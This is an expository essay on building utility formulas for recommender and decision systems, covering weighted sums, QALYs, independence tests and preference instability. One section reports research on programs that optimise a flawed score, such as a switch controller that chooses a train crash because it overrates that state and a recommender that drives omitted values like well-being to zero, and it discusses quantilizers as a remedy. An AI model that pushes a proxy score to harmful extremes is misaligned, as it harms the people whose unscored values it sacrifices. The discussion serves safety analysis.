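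Dawes's example of a policy success shows the same thing. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point handgun bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these ratings, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power than the old one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it.

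Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated and that any weights would have chosen one of them. The ratings and the dominance check therefore ruled out every other bullet. Equal weights then settled how much extra risk of injury was acceptable for more stopping power, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

Interactions also matter more among such options. The formula for the ellipses can be rewritten as:

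ij + jk + ik = ½[(i + j + k)² − (i² + j² + k²)]

If the options all have the same total, only the second part varies, and a sum doesn't measure it. An option with levels of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1.5 and a true value of 0.75. One with levels of 1, 0.55 and 0 has a higher total, 1.55, but a lower true value, 0.55. Choosing by the sum therefore selects the worse option, even though the sum had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

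A weighted sum may also recommend an extreme option. Suppose the person from the job example, for whom pay and free time reinforce each other, can negotiate any contract for which the two scores add up to 1. With weights of 0.51 on pay and 0.49 on free time, the sum recommends the contract with the best pay and no free time, although she would prefer an even split. With the weights swapped, it recommends the contract with the most free time and the lowest pay. The same sum might do no harm if she were choosing among three ordinary jobs, because none of them would be that extreme.

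### Searching for the highest score

A program that searches thousands of options is more likely to find one that its formula overrates than a program that searches only a few. Suppose that each score is the option's true value plus an unrelated error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten options has an average score of about 2.2, of which 1.1 is true value and 1.1 is error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has an average score of about 5.4, of which 2.7 is true value and 2.7 is error. On average, the larger search finds a better option, but the score overstates that option's value by more.

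Searching for the highest-scoring option does harm when the largest scoring errors are on bad options. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. The people in charge value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The program scores the first three settings correctly, but it chooses the crash because it gives that setting a score of 1.

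Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to rule out by testing accuracy. If there are finitely many states and people rate none as perfect, a test that allows even one wrong score can pass a function that scores the worst state highest. If people rate some states as perfect, the test can allow more errors and still rule this out, because the function would also have to underrate all of those states. In a model with continuous states, where small errors don't count, no test of this kind is strict enough.

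These theorems show that a disastrous scoring function can pass the test, not that a questionnaire or a training method is likely to produce one. They also describe what happens in the limit as the program gets better at finding high scores. A program that finds only moderately high scores may never reach the bad state.

For this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit the search, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one disastrous option among 1,000 has the top score, an ordinary program always picks it, but a quantilizer that draws evenly from the top 100 picks it one time in 100. However, the quantilizer also usually misses the best option. A booking site can do better by showing the traveller ten high-scoring flights, as long as she can recognise a bad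 one.

### When the score leaves out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a program that changes the world to raise its score, when the score leaves out something the person cares about. In the paper's model, the person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The score rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the others.

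"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the program settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its utility function is at its minimum. Otherwise, the program could reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise an included one. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem says when it is a disaster. Choose any level of utility, however low. Raising the score will eventually push the person below it if two conditions hold:

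- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough
- moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level

The second condition is an informal version of a mathematical requirement that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility is closed and bounded. Diminishing returns can satisfy this requirement, for example when utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, each further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the theorem needs this condition. Without it, some incomplete score can rise as far as possible while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

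"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the problem with a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No level can fall below 0, and because attention is limited, the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The program's score includes only revenue and engagement.

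| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Program's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, so someone who checked the program halfway would conclude that the score was working. Continuing past that point makes things worse than they were at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one remedy, making the program leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any rise in a correctly chosen score is then a real gain. In the example, however, diversity and well-being would stay at 7, and the program could not improve anything. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

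Another remedy is to update the score as the program works. The person includes in the score the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility from each unit of resources spent on them. Small changes then help the person, if the program doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the example, the person should start with revenue and engagement, and stop the program when all four levels reach 5.

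Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the program trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and keeps the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state if returns diminish smoothly. In the example, trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5, and trading engagement against well-being brings those to 5 as well, for a total of 20. The person still has to know which attributes matter most at each step, and the program must not interfere with her changes.

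According to Cross and colleagues, a 2026 review by Neth found this work insightful but argued that it considers too few kinds of score. A score might include every attribute but simplify how they combine, as a weighted sum often does, and the mistake can then do much less harm. If the recommender's score included all four attributes but counted revenue twice, the levels would end at about 7.6, 3.8, 3.8 and 3.8, totaling 18.9. However, Cross and colleagues find that under some conditions even a score that depends on every attribute can lead to the worst result.

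None of this applies directly to a site that ranks a fixed list of flights. Ranking doesn't change the flights, so the traveller can't do worse than the worst one on the list. But airlines may change their flights in response to the ranking. If a site ranks flights by fare alone, an airline can move up by cutting legroom and lowering the fare. The airlines are then searching for flights that score well, even though the site only ranks the flights it is given.

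### The quality-adjusted life year

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is probably the most widely used utility formula with a product in it:

u = y × h(q)

Here y is the number of years a person lives in health state q, and h(q) is a score for that state, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than being dead. Suppose a patient with constant pain would give up three of her ten remaining years to live without it, so her present state scores 0.7. Her ten years in this state are worth 7. An operation would relieve most of the pain, raising the score to 0.9, but leave her with eight years. Those years are worth 7.2, so the operation is the better choice under the formula.

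Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, give three conditions under which this formula is a person's utility function:

- **Mutual utility independence:** her ranking of gambles on years of life doesn't depend on her health, and her ranking of gambles on health doesn't depend on how long she will live.
- **Constant proportional trade-off:** she would give up the same share of her remaining life for better health, however long that life is. If she would give up three years of ten, she would also give up six of twenty.
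- **Risk neutrality over life-years:** in a given state of health, she is indifferent between a gamble on years of life and its average.

Mutual utility independence gives the general form for two attributes, k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂, where u₁ is the utility of years and u₂ is the utility of health. Health makes no difference when there are no years left, so k₂ must be 0, which leaves a function of years multiplied by a function of health. Constant proportional trade-off then requires the function of years to be a power, yʳ, because only a power changes by the same factor when years are cut by the same proportion, whatever the length of life. Risk neutrality sets r to 1.

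The conditions for the QALY model overlap. *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) shows that the model holds if the person is risk neutral over years in every state of health and indifferent between health states when she has no time left. Her utility in each health state q is then a straight line in years with slope h(q), and all the lines start from the same point.

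The third condition matters only when there is risk. Suppose the operation carries a 2 percent chance of immediate death. The formula still gives it a value of 0.98 × 7.2, or 7.06, which is more than the 7 for living with the pain. But if the patient is averse to risk and r is 0.5, the operation is worth 0.98 × √7.2, or 2.63, which is less than the √7, or 2.65, for living with the pain. She should refuse the operation, even though the formula ranks every sure outcome as she does.

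### What experiments found

Mutual utility independence has some support. In a 1988 study, Miyamoto and Eraker asked hospital patients about years of life in good and in poor health, and most patients' attitudes to gambles on survival were roughly the same in both. These patients' answers were later used to train the networks that contain rules about gambles.

Constant proportional trade-off describes people's preferences less well when they have little time left. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered longer survival but would take away their normal speech, which radiation would preserve. Many would give up some years to keep their voice if they expected to live a long time, but almost none would give up any time when they had less than about five years. For the patient in pain,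 the formula gives the same recommendation if both of her life expectancies are a fifth as long, since 1.6 years at 0.9 is worth 1.44 and two years at 0.7 is worth 1.40. But if she reacts as those volunteers did, she will prefer the two years.

The same researchers had found risk aversion in interviews with 14 patients, reported in *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978). Surgery gave a better chance of surviving for five years, but some patients could die in the operation, so radiation could be the better choice for those who cared most about the next few years. The sample was small, but everyone in it had the disease.

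Some people want to live in a bad state for a while but not for long, and this preference is the hardest one for the formula to handle. In a 1982 paper, Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues called the limit the maximal endurable time. No value of h(q) can represent this preference. If h(q) is positive, every extra year raises utility, and if it is negative, as for states worse than death, every year lowers it, including the first. The preference also violates the independence condition, because good health has no such limit.

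Standard questions can fail to show that the model doesn't fit a person's preferences. Stalmeier, Wakker and Bezembinder (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, asked people about living with severe migraine for either 10 or 20 years and then dying. Many preferred 10 years. But when they said how many healthy years would be as good as each period, they typically gave a higher number for the 20 years. A system that relied on those numbers would recommend the longer period to people who had said they wanted the shorter one.

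For a single patient, a system can often avoid the problem by describing the actual options and letting her choose between ten years with pain and eight years with less pain, including the risk of surgery. QALYs are still useful for a first comparison of many treatments, but a margin of 0.2 is too small to justify choosing for her.

### From one patient to a public budget

Health services also use QALYs to decide which treatments to pay for. They use average scores and add up different people's gains. Suppose one programme gives 100 people one extra QALY each, and another that costs the same gives ten people nine each. The first produces 100 QALYs and the second 90, so a service that maximises the total chooses the first.

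Defenders say that the psychological experiments aren't relevant to this use. *QALYs: The Basics* (Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire, 2009) describes the conventional use as serving a decision maker whose main aim is to maximize a population's health on a limited budget. For that purpose, the QALY measures health and doesn't have to predict what each patient would choose. Someone has to compare cancer drugs with hip replacements, and an explicit formula at least lets critics see how the comparison works.

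This answers some of the objections well. If 10,000 people have an operation with a 2 percent risk of death, about 200 will die, and a service can plan for that total with little uncertainty. It doesn't need to copy an individual's fear of being one of them. A patient who dislikes the risk can still decline an operation that the service funds.

Adding up different people's gains requires a further assumption, which none of the three conditions supports. A patient's answers about how she would trade years for health in her own life don't show whether nine QALYs for one person are worth more than one QALY each for eight people. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first can accept every person's score and still reject the total as a measure of which outcome is better.

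The health score also has a different effect when a service uses it to compare patients. A score of 0.7 helps the patient in pain find the treatment that suits her, but in a comparison with other patients it makes ten extra years for her count as 7, while ten extra years for someone in full health count as 10. Saving her life therefore appears to be worth less. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the cost-effectiveness of drugs in the United States, also publishes a measure that counts added years equally whatever the patient's health. This measure removes that disadvantage but still adds up gains without regard to who receives them.

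### What changed

When a model that worked in one place fails in another, it helps to ask what is different, because the repairs are different.

When a model built from other people's preferences is used for a new person, her own answers can often repair it. The average patient's health scores may be wrong for someone with two years to live, and one traveller's value of time is wrong for another. If the formula fits her preferences, new weights are enough. Otherwise, the formula may need a product term or a limit on how long she would accept some health state.

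When the options change, the person's earlier answers may still be right but no longer be enough. Adding a $1,000 flight can stretch the cost scale and distort the weights. A program that switches from ranking three jobs to designing contracts can reach combinations of attributes that the person was never asked about. Repeating the old questions won't help then, so someone has to ask about the new combinations or limit how far the program may search.

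A person's preferences among the same options may change with her situation, for instance when her employer stops paying for her flights. A conditional rule can handle this if the system has data on the change. Some changes happen gradually, as when a patient approaches the limit of what she can endure, so a preference she stated at the start of treatment may need checking later.

When a model is put to a new use, its recommendations can lack justification even if every number in it is correct. For example, a health service can't work out how to divide money between patients by interviewing more of them about their own lives. It needs a separate judgement about fairness from people with the authority to make one.

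## Why the assumptions are hard to check

A developer needs to know which assumption has failed before choosing between new weights, a product term and a conditional rule. Developers can test the independence conditions directly by asking a person to make the same comparison in different circumstances. Each question is simple, but a thorough check takes more questions than building the model does, and people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to independence.

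### What answer refutes each condition

To test whether fare and travel time are preferentially independent of the layover, an analyst finds two flights that a traveller likes equally. The second traveller values an hour at $40 on a nonstop flight, so she is indifferent between eight hours nonstop for $300 and six hours nonstop for $380. The analyst then adds a layover to both flights without changing the fares or total times. If the condition held, the traveller would still be indifferent. But saving two hours is worth only $20 to her when there is a layover, so she prefers the eight-hour flight and the condition fails.

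The test is sensitive only if it starts from indifference. If the six-hour flight cost $310, she would choose it with or without a layover, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the pair had passed.

To test utility independence, the analyst asks the traveller about gambles. He might ask what certain travel time would be as good as an even chance of four or twelve hours, first on a cheap nonstop flight and then on an expensive one with a layover. Answers of nine hours and eight hours would refute the condition. Two answers of nine hours would support it only weakly, since her attitude to other gambles on time could still differ between the flights. If time has five levels and she ranks gambles by expected utility, three answers determine her whole utility function for time, so a full test takes three questions for each combination of the other attributes.

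Additive independence fails if a person prefers one of two gambles that give the same probabilities for each attribute separately. In *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences* (von Winterfeldt, 1976), people compared even-chance gambles for combinations of gasoline and ground beef. They tended to prefer balanced results to extreme ones. For example, a person with this tendency would rather have an even chance of gasoline alone or beef alone than an even chance of both or neither. The tendency was strong regardless of the instructions or how people gave their answers. It also seemed unrelated to their attitude to risk for a single good, so an analyst could not have predicted it from questions about one good at a time.

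### How many questions a full check needs

Mutual preferential independence requires all 1,022 groups of ten attributes to pass. Nine pairs are enough because of Gorman's theorem about overlapping groups, which Keeney extended to gambles. Suppose that each of the nine pairs joins attribute 1 to a different one of the others, and that all nine pass. The theorem then covers every other group:

- {1, 2, 3} is the union of {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and adding more pairs gives every larger group that contains attribute 1
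- {1} is the overlap of those two pairs, and {2} is what remains of {1, 2} without it
- {2, 3} contains the attributes that are in only one of the two pairs, and unions of such groups give every larger group without attribute 1

Any nine pairs are enough if they link all ten attributes together, so an analyst can choose the pairs that people find easiest to compare. Keeney's general version of the theorem implies that four groups of four attributes can also be enough, if every two groups share one attribute that no other group contains. But a person would then have to compare combinations of four attributes at a time, and Keeney expected smaller groups to be easier to check.

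The theorem reduces the number of groups to check but not the number of situations to check each group in. If every attribute has five levels, the eight attributes outside a pair have 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations of levels. The pair is independent only if the person ranks the pair's own combinations in the same order in every one of those situations.

A modest check would find one indifference for each of nine pairs of attributes, then repeat each comparison eight times, changing a different one of the other attributes each time. That takes at least 81 questions, about twice the 40 answers needed to build an additive model, and finding an indifference usually takes several questions. The check would still miss an interaction that appears only when two other attributes change together. For example, a traveller might pay less to save an hour only if the flight is overnight and has a layover.

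A pair of attributes that passes the test has therefore passed only at the levels the analyst asked about. The volunteers who imagined having cancer of the larynx would have passed if the questions had been about long lives, and failed if they had been about short ones.

If all nine pairs contain the same attribute and pass, extending the model to gambles requires testing only that attribute for utility independence. If it passes too, the formula is multiplicative or additive. The analyst can tell which with one comparison of gambles on a single pair, because every pair interacts in the multiplicative formula and none does in the additive one. Without these results, the analyst would have to compare gambles on each of the 45 possible pairs, at many levels of the other attributes.

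### Testing the sum directly

Additive value functions have other consequences that an analyst can test. They come from conjoint measurement, the theory of when a ranking of combinations could result from adding up separate values. The Thomsen condition is one of them, but it requires exact indifferences. A related condition, double cancellation, needs only preferences. Suppose that a traveller prefers:

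- $300 for 8 hours to $360 for 6
- $360 for 10 hours to $420 for 8

The values of $360 and of 8 hours cancel as before, so any additive value function that fits her earlier choices implies that she prefers a 10-hour flight for $300 to a 6-hour flight for $420. If she would choose the 6-hour flight instead, no additive value function fits her preferences.

Many sets of answers don't test whether a sum fits the person's preferences. If she preferred $360 for 6 hours to $300 for 8, the two statements would no longer combine in this way, so a sum could fit either answer to the last comparison.

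Attributes with more levels have longer conditions, in which more terms cancel. A program can check all the conditions at once by searching for scores that satisfy every inequality. This is easy for a computer, since ten attributes with five levels each have only 50 unknown scores. But many different sets of scores usually fit a short list of answers. Finding one set shows that some sum fits the answers so far, but the next answer may still rule out every sum.

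### Testing with records of purchases

A booking site might prefer to test independence on the purchases it has already recorded rather than question its users. Each purchase shows that the buyer preferred what she bought to everything else she could have bought for the same money. Economists call preferences separable if the ranking of bundles within a group of goods does not depend on the other goods. This is the same as preferential independence for that group.

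*Testing for separability is hard* (Echenique, 2014) proves that deciding whether a set of purchases fits separable preferences is NP-complete, even with nine goods. No known method is therefore fast in every case. The difficulty comes from pairs of bundles that the buyer never chose between directly. Separability requires her to rank two such bundles the same way whatever else she buys, but the records may not show which she prefers. A program has to try both rankings, and one that fits some purchases may contradict others. Echenique constructed records for which this is as hard as finding values for a list of variables that make many statements true at once, a standard problem in logic.

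He offers this as the reason economists assume separability everywhere and almost never test it. A study of supermarket purchases, for example, usually leaves out what the same people spend on everything else. However, the theorem is about large sets of records. A computer could probably run the test on one traveller's dozen bookings, though so few records would rule out very little.

The stricter assumption that utility is a sum over the groups is easier to test, because its conditions are linear. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) uses these conditions to estimate what share of possible behaviour the assumption allows when there are 24 goods. With three groups of eight goods, it allows 66 percent, so even someone choosing at random would often pass. With six groups of four, it allows only 0.5 percent, so passing is much stronger evidence. Separability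 without a sum allows at most 73 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

### What a failed test can mean

In von Winterfeldt's experiment, people adjusted one gamble or bundle until it was as good as a standard, then compared the two again in other contexts. Every independence condition failed, partly because people tended to prefer the option they had adjusted, whatever the context. Von Winterfeldt could not tell whether they had matched the options badly or changed their preferences afterward. This bias is separate from any interaction between attributes, and an analyst can guard against it by also repeating the original comparison. If a traveller now prefers the six-hour flight even when both flights are nonstop, the layover can't explain that preference.

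A person may also misunderstand the question. When the analyst adds a layover to both flights and means everything else to stay the same, the traveller may still assume that the journeys become longer or that she could miss a connection. She is then comparing different flights from the ones the analyst intended.

Even when people understand a question, they don't always answer it the same way twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another. When almost everyone agreed about a case, people departed from their own usual answer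 at most 1 percent of the time. For controversial cases, the paper reports a rate of about 10 to 18 percent, although its figures for individual cases imply 10 to 14 percent.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the unusual answers, since people took longer over them. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. Answers were less stable when a weighted sum fitted to the person's own choices gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for independence tests, because they are designed to start with options the person likes equally.

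A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates. The 404 people in the analysis had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when each patient had more advantages over the other.

These rates are high enough to make a strict test almost useless. Suppose a traveller's preferences satisfy an independence condition, but each answer has a 14 percent chance of differing from her usual one. If the analyst asks for her preference in two contexts, the two answers will disagree 24 percent of the time. With nine such pairs, the chance that at least one appears to violate the condition is 92 percent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would take 54 questions and lower that chance only to about 62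 percent. The analyst therefore has to look for differences larger than the traveller's ordinary inconsistency, and will miss small interactions.

### Noise or a change of mind

Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. About half the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and stopped reading everything, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A system should rely on their earlier answers if they were tired and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered, but the choices alone don't show which happened.

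The models can also make people seem to change more than they do. Boerstler and colleagues generated answers by applying the same list of rules without error in every session, then fitted models to each session's answers. In their larger study, weighted sums fitted to different sessions disagreed on 10.7 percent of possible comparisons, compared with 17.3 percent for real participants. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from fitting a formula to a few dozen answers.

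### What people say about their own decisions

Interviews can reveal reasons that choices alone don't show. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States in 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants discussed which facts about patients should matter, then explained their choices in three comparisons between patients who needed a kidney.

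Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because they had learned that patients live for an average of five to ten years on dialysis. Keswani and colleagues treat thresholds as evidence against linear models, which is right if the score has to rise in a straight line. But an additive model can add points for having any dependents and none for additional ones, so a threshold of this kind doesn't show that attributes interact.

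Two other habits are harder to represent as a sum of scores. Some people ignored small differences. Someone who ignores a two-year gap on the waiting list but not a four-year gap would treat five years as equal to seven, and seven as equal to nine, but five as different from nine. No fixed scores for waiting time can produce that pattern. Other people let one feature change the importance of another. For example, two participants counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young.

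Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but began to use it as a sign of quality of life while thinking about a particular pair. An analyst who asked for this person's weights at the start and tested them at the end would find a contradiction, but the person had formed the preference partly by considering the question. Six participants said they were uncertain about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

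These counts can't serve as estimates for the general population. The sample was small and consisted of lay people in the United States, not doctors or patients, making hypothetical decisions. Two of the three comparisons were likely to produce hesitation because they came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to them. People's explanations may also differ from what actually influenced them, and a judgment about which stranger deserves a kidney may be less settled than a preference about one's own flights. Still, the interviews show that these ways of deciding exist and that a standard questionnaire could easily miss them.

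### Why accurate predictions don't confirm the formula

A developer who can't test every condition might fit the model to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. This tests prediction well but is a poor way to check whether the formula is right. By 1976, experiments had repeatedly found correlations above 0.8, and often above 0.9, between additive models and people's overall judgments. As von Winterfeldt noted, a sum can also approximate non-additive preferences very well, as it did for the values of ellipses, yet researchers usually took these correlations as support for the additive form.

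A model can predict every choice correctly and still leave open how the person decides. In their smaller study, Boerstler and colleagues used a list of rules that gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. Ties go to the patient who drank less, then to the one with fewer crimes, and finally to the one who would gain more decades of life. Each feature has three levels, so two patients differ by at most two steps on any feature. A weighted sum produces the same choices if it gives 27 points for each dependent, 9 for each step down in drinking, 3 for each fewer crime and 1 for each decade gained. The largest possible advantage on the last three features is 18 + 6 + 2 = 26 points, which is less than the 27 for one dependent. Likewise, one step in drinking or crimes outweighs the largest combined advantage on the features below it.

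The sum and the rules therefore agree on all 6,561 comparisons within the original range of levels and disagree only when a level falls outside it. Suppose that two patients have the same number of dependents and the same history of drinking, but the first has committed one more crime and would gain four more decades of life. The rules favor the second patient, while the sum favors the first by one point.

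Poor predictions don't refute a formula, because the person may be inconsistent. In a study of 404 people, one type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. A developer can learn more about the formula by finding comparisons on which two plausible formulas disagree and asking the person about those, several times if necessary. Randomly chosen comparisons are less useful because they include many easy ones that almost any formula gets right.

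### Recommending without full verification

Since full verification is impractical, systems need ways to limit the harm from a wrong model. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which changes the estimates and checks whether the recommendation changes. Suppose the first traveller is unsure of her rates of exchange, and values an hour at $20 to $40 and a nonstop flight at $120 to $185. Flight 2 costs $250 more than Flight 1 but saves two hours and a layover. If the system varies one rate and keeps the other at its original value, Flight 1 always wins. If both rates are at their highest, Flight 2's advantages are worth $265 and it wins by $15. The system has to vary the rates together to find this case, and even then it tests only models that add up the attributes.

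A system can also choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. With the same ranges, Flight 1 could leave the traveller at most $15 worse off than Flight 2. Flight 2 could leave her $90 worse off than Flight 1, because its advantages might be worth only $160. The system therefore recommends Flight 1.

Boutilier and colleagues use the same calculation to decide what to ask next. One strategy is to ask about the value with the widest range. Another, which worked much better in their experiments, is to ask about values that affect the current recommendation and its strongest alternative. If the traveller's value for a free meal were very uncertain but both flights included one, the first strategy might lead to a question about the meal, while the second would lead to one about time or the layover. If she said she wouldn't pay more than $170 for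 a nonstop flight, Flight 1 would be at least as good for any other values within their ranges, and the questions could stop.

The guarantee covers only the utility functions that the system considers. Boutilier and colleagues assume a generalized additive form because problems of realistic size are too hard to solve without some structure. Someone still has to choose the groups of attributes. Suppose a system assumes a plain sum and asks the second traveller about one attribute at a time, with the others at their worst levels. She would pay $10 to save an hour on a flight with a layover, and $80 to make a 12-hour flight nonstop. The system values Flight 2's advantages at $100, recommends Flight 1 and calculates that her regret can't be above zero, although she actually prefers Flight 2 by $30.

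A mistaken answer can also rule out the person's true utility function. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, avoid this by giving each candidate function a probability, as GUIDE does, so that no answer can eliminate a candidate. Their method also plans several questions ahead instead of picking the one that looks most informative now. But in their main application every candidate is an additive value function, so no answer can lead the system to a non-additive one.

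Another precaution is to fit several formulas to the same answers and check whether they recommend the same option. If they don't, the system can ask the person to choose between the recommended options. But matching recommendations can be misleading. When fitted to the second traveller's answers about one attribute at a time, the additive and multiplicative formulas both recommend Flight 1. Only a formula that scores time and layover together would recommend Flight 2, and someone has to think of including it.

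A system can also show the person its model, ideally as a statement she can judge, such as "you would pay $30 to save an hour, with or without a layover". Her agreement is limited evidence that the model is right. In the kidney interviews, many participants said that assigning weights to features best matched how they decided, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Showing the traveller two flights whose ranking depends on the assumption would give her something more definite to object to, but the system can do this only for assumptions its developer has thought to question.

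Finally, a system can decline to recommend one option and show the best few instead. This works well only if it recognises when it doesn't know enough. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied language models in kidney decisions where people could say they were undecided. Fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) made the models undecided more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. A system that relies on calculated regret can instead be too certain. It would still recommend one option to the second traveller, because its own figures show no remaining uncertainty.

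### What European law requires developers to record

Some developers will have to write down their assumptions even if they can't verify them. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems before they go on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, and how much its different parameters matter. For a system that uses a weighted sum, this should cover the decision to add up the attributes and the role of the weights.

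The duty covers only some of the systems discussed here. A flight recommender is not normally high-risk. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding which emergency patients to treat first, but not recommending investments as such. A program that recommends treatments can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment.

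These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

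Annex IV also requires developers to describe how they tested the system, but it doesn't mention testing independence conditions or anything else specific to preferences. A developer could state that the system assumes a weighted sum and report how accurately it predicts choices, without asking users whether a layover changes how much they value an hour.
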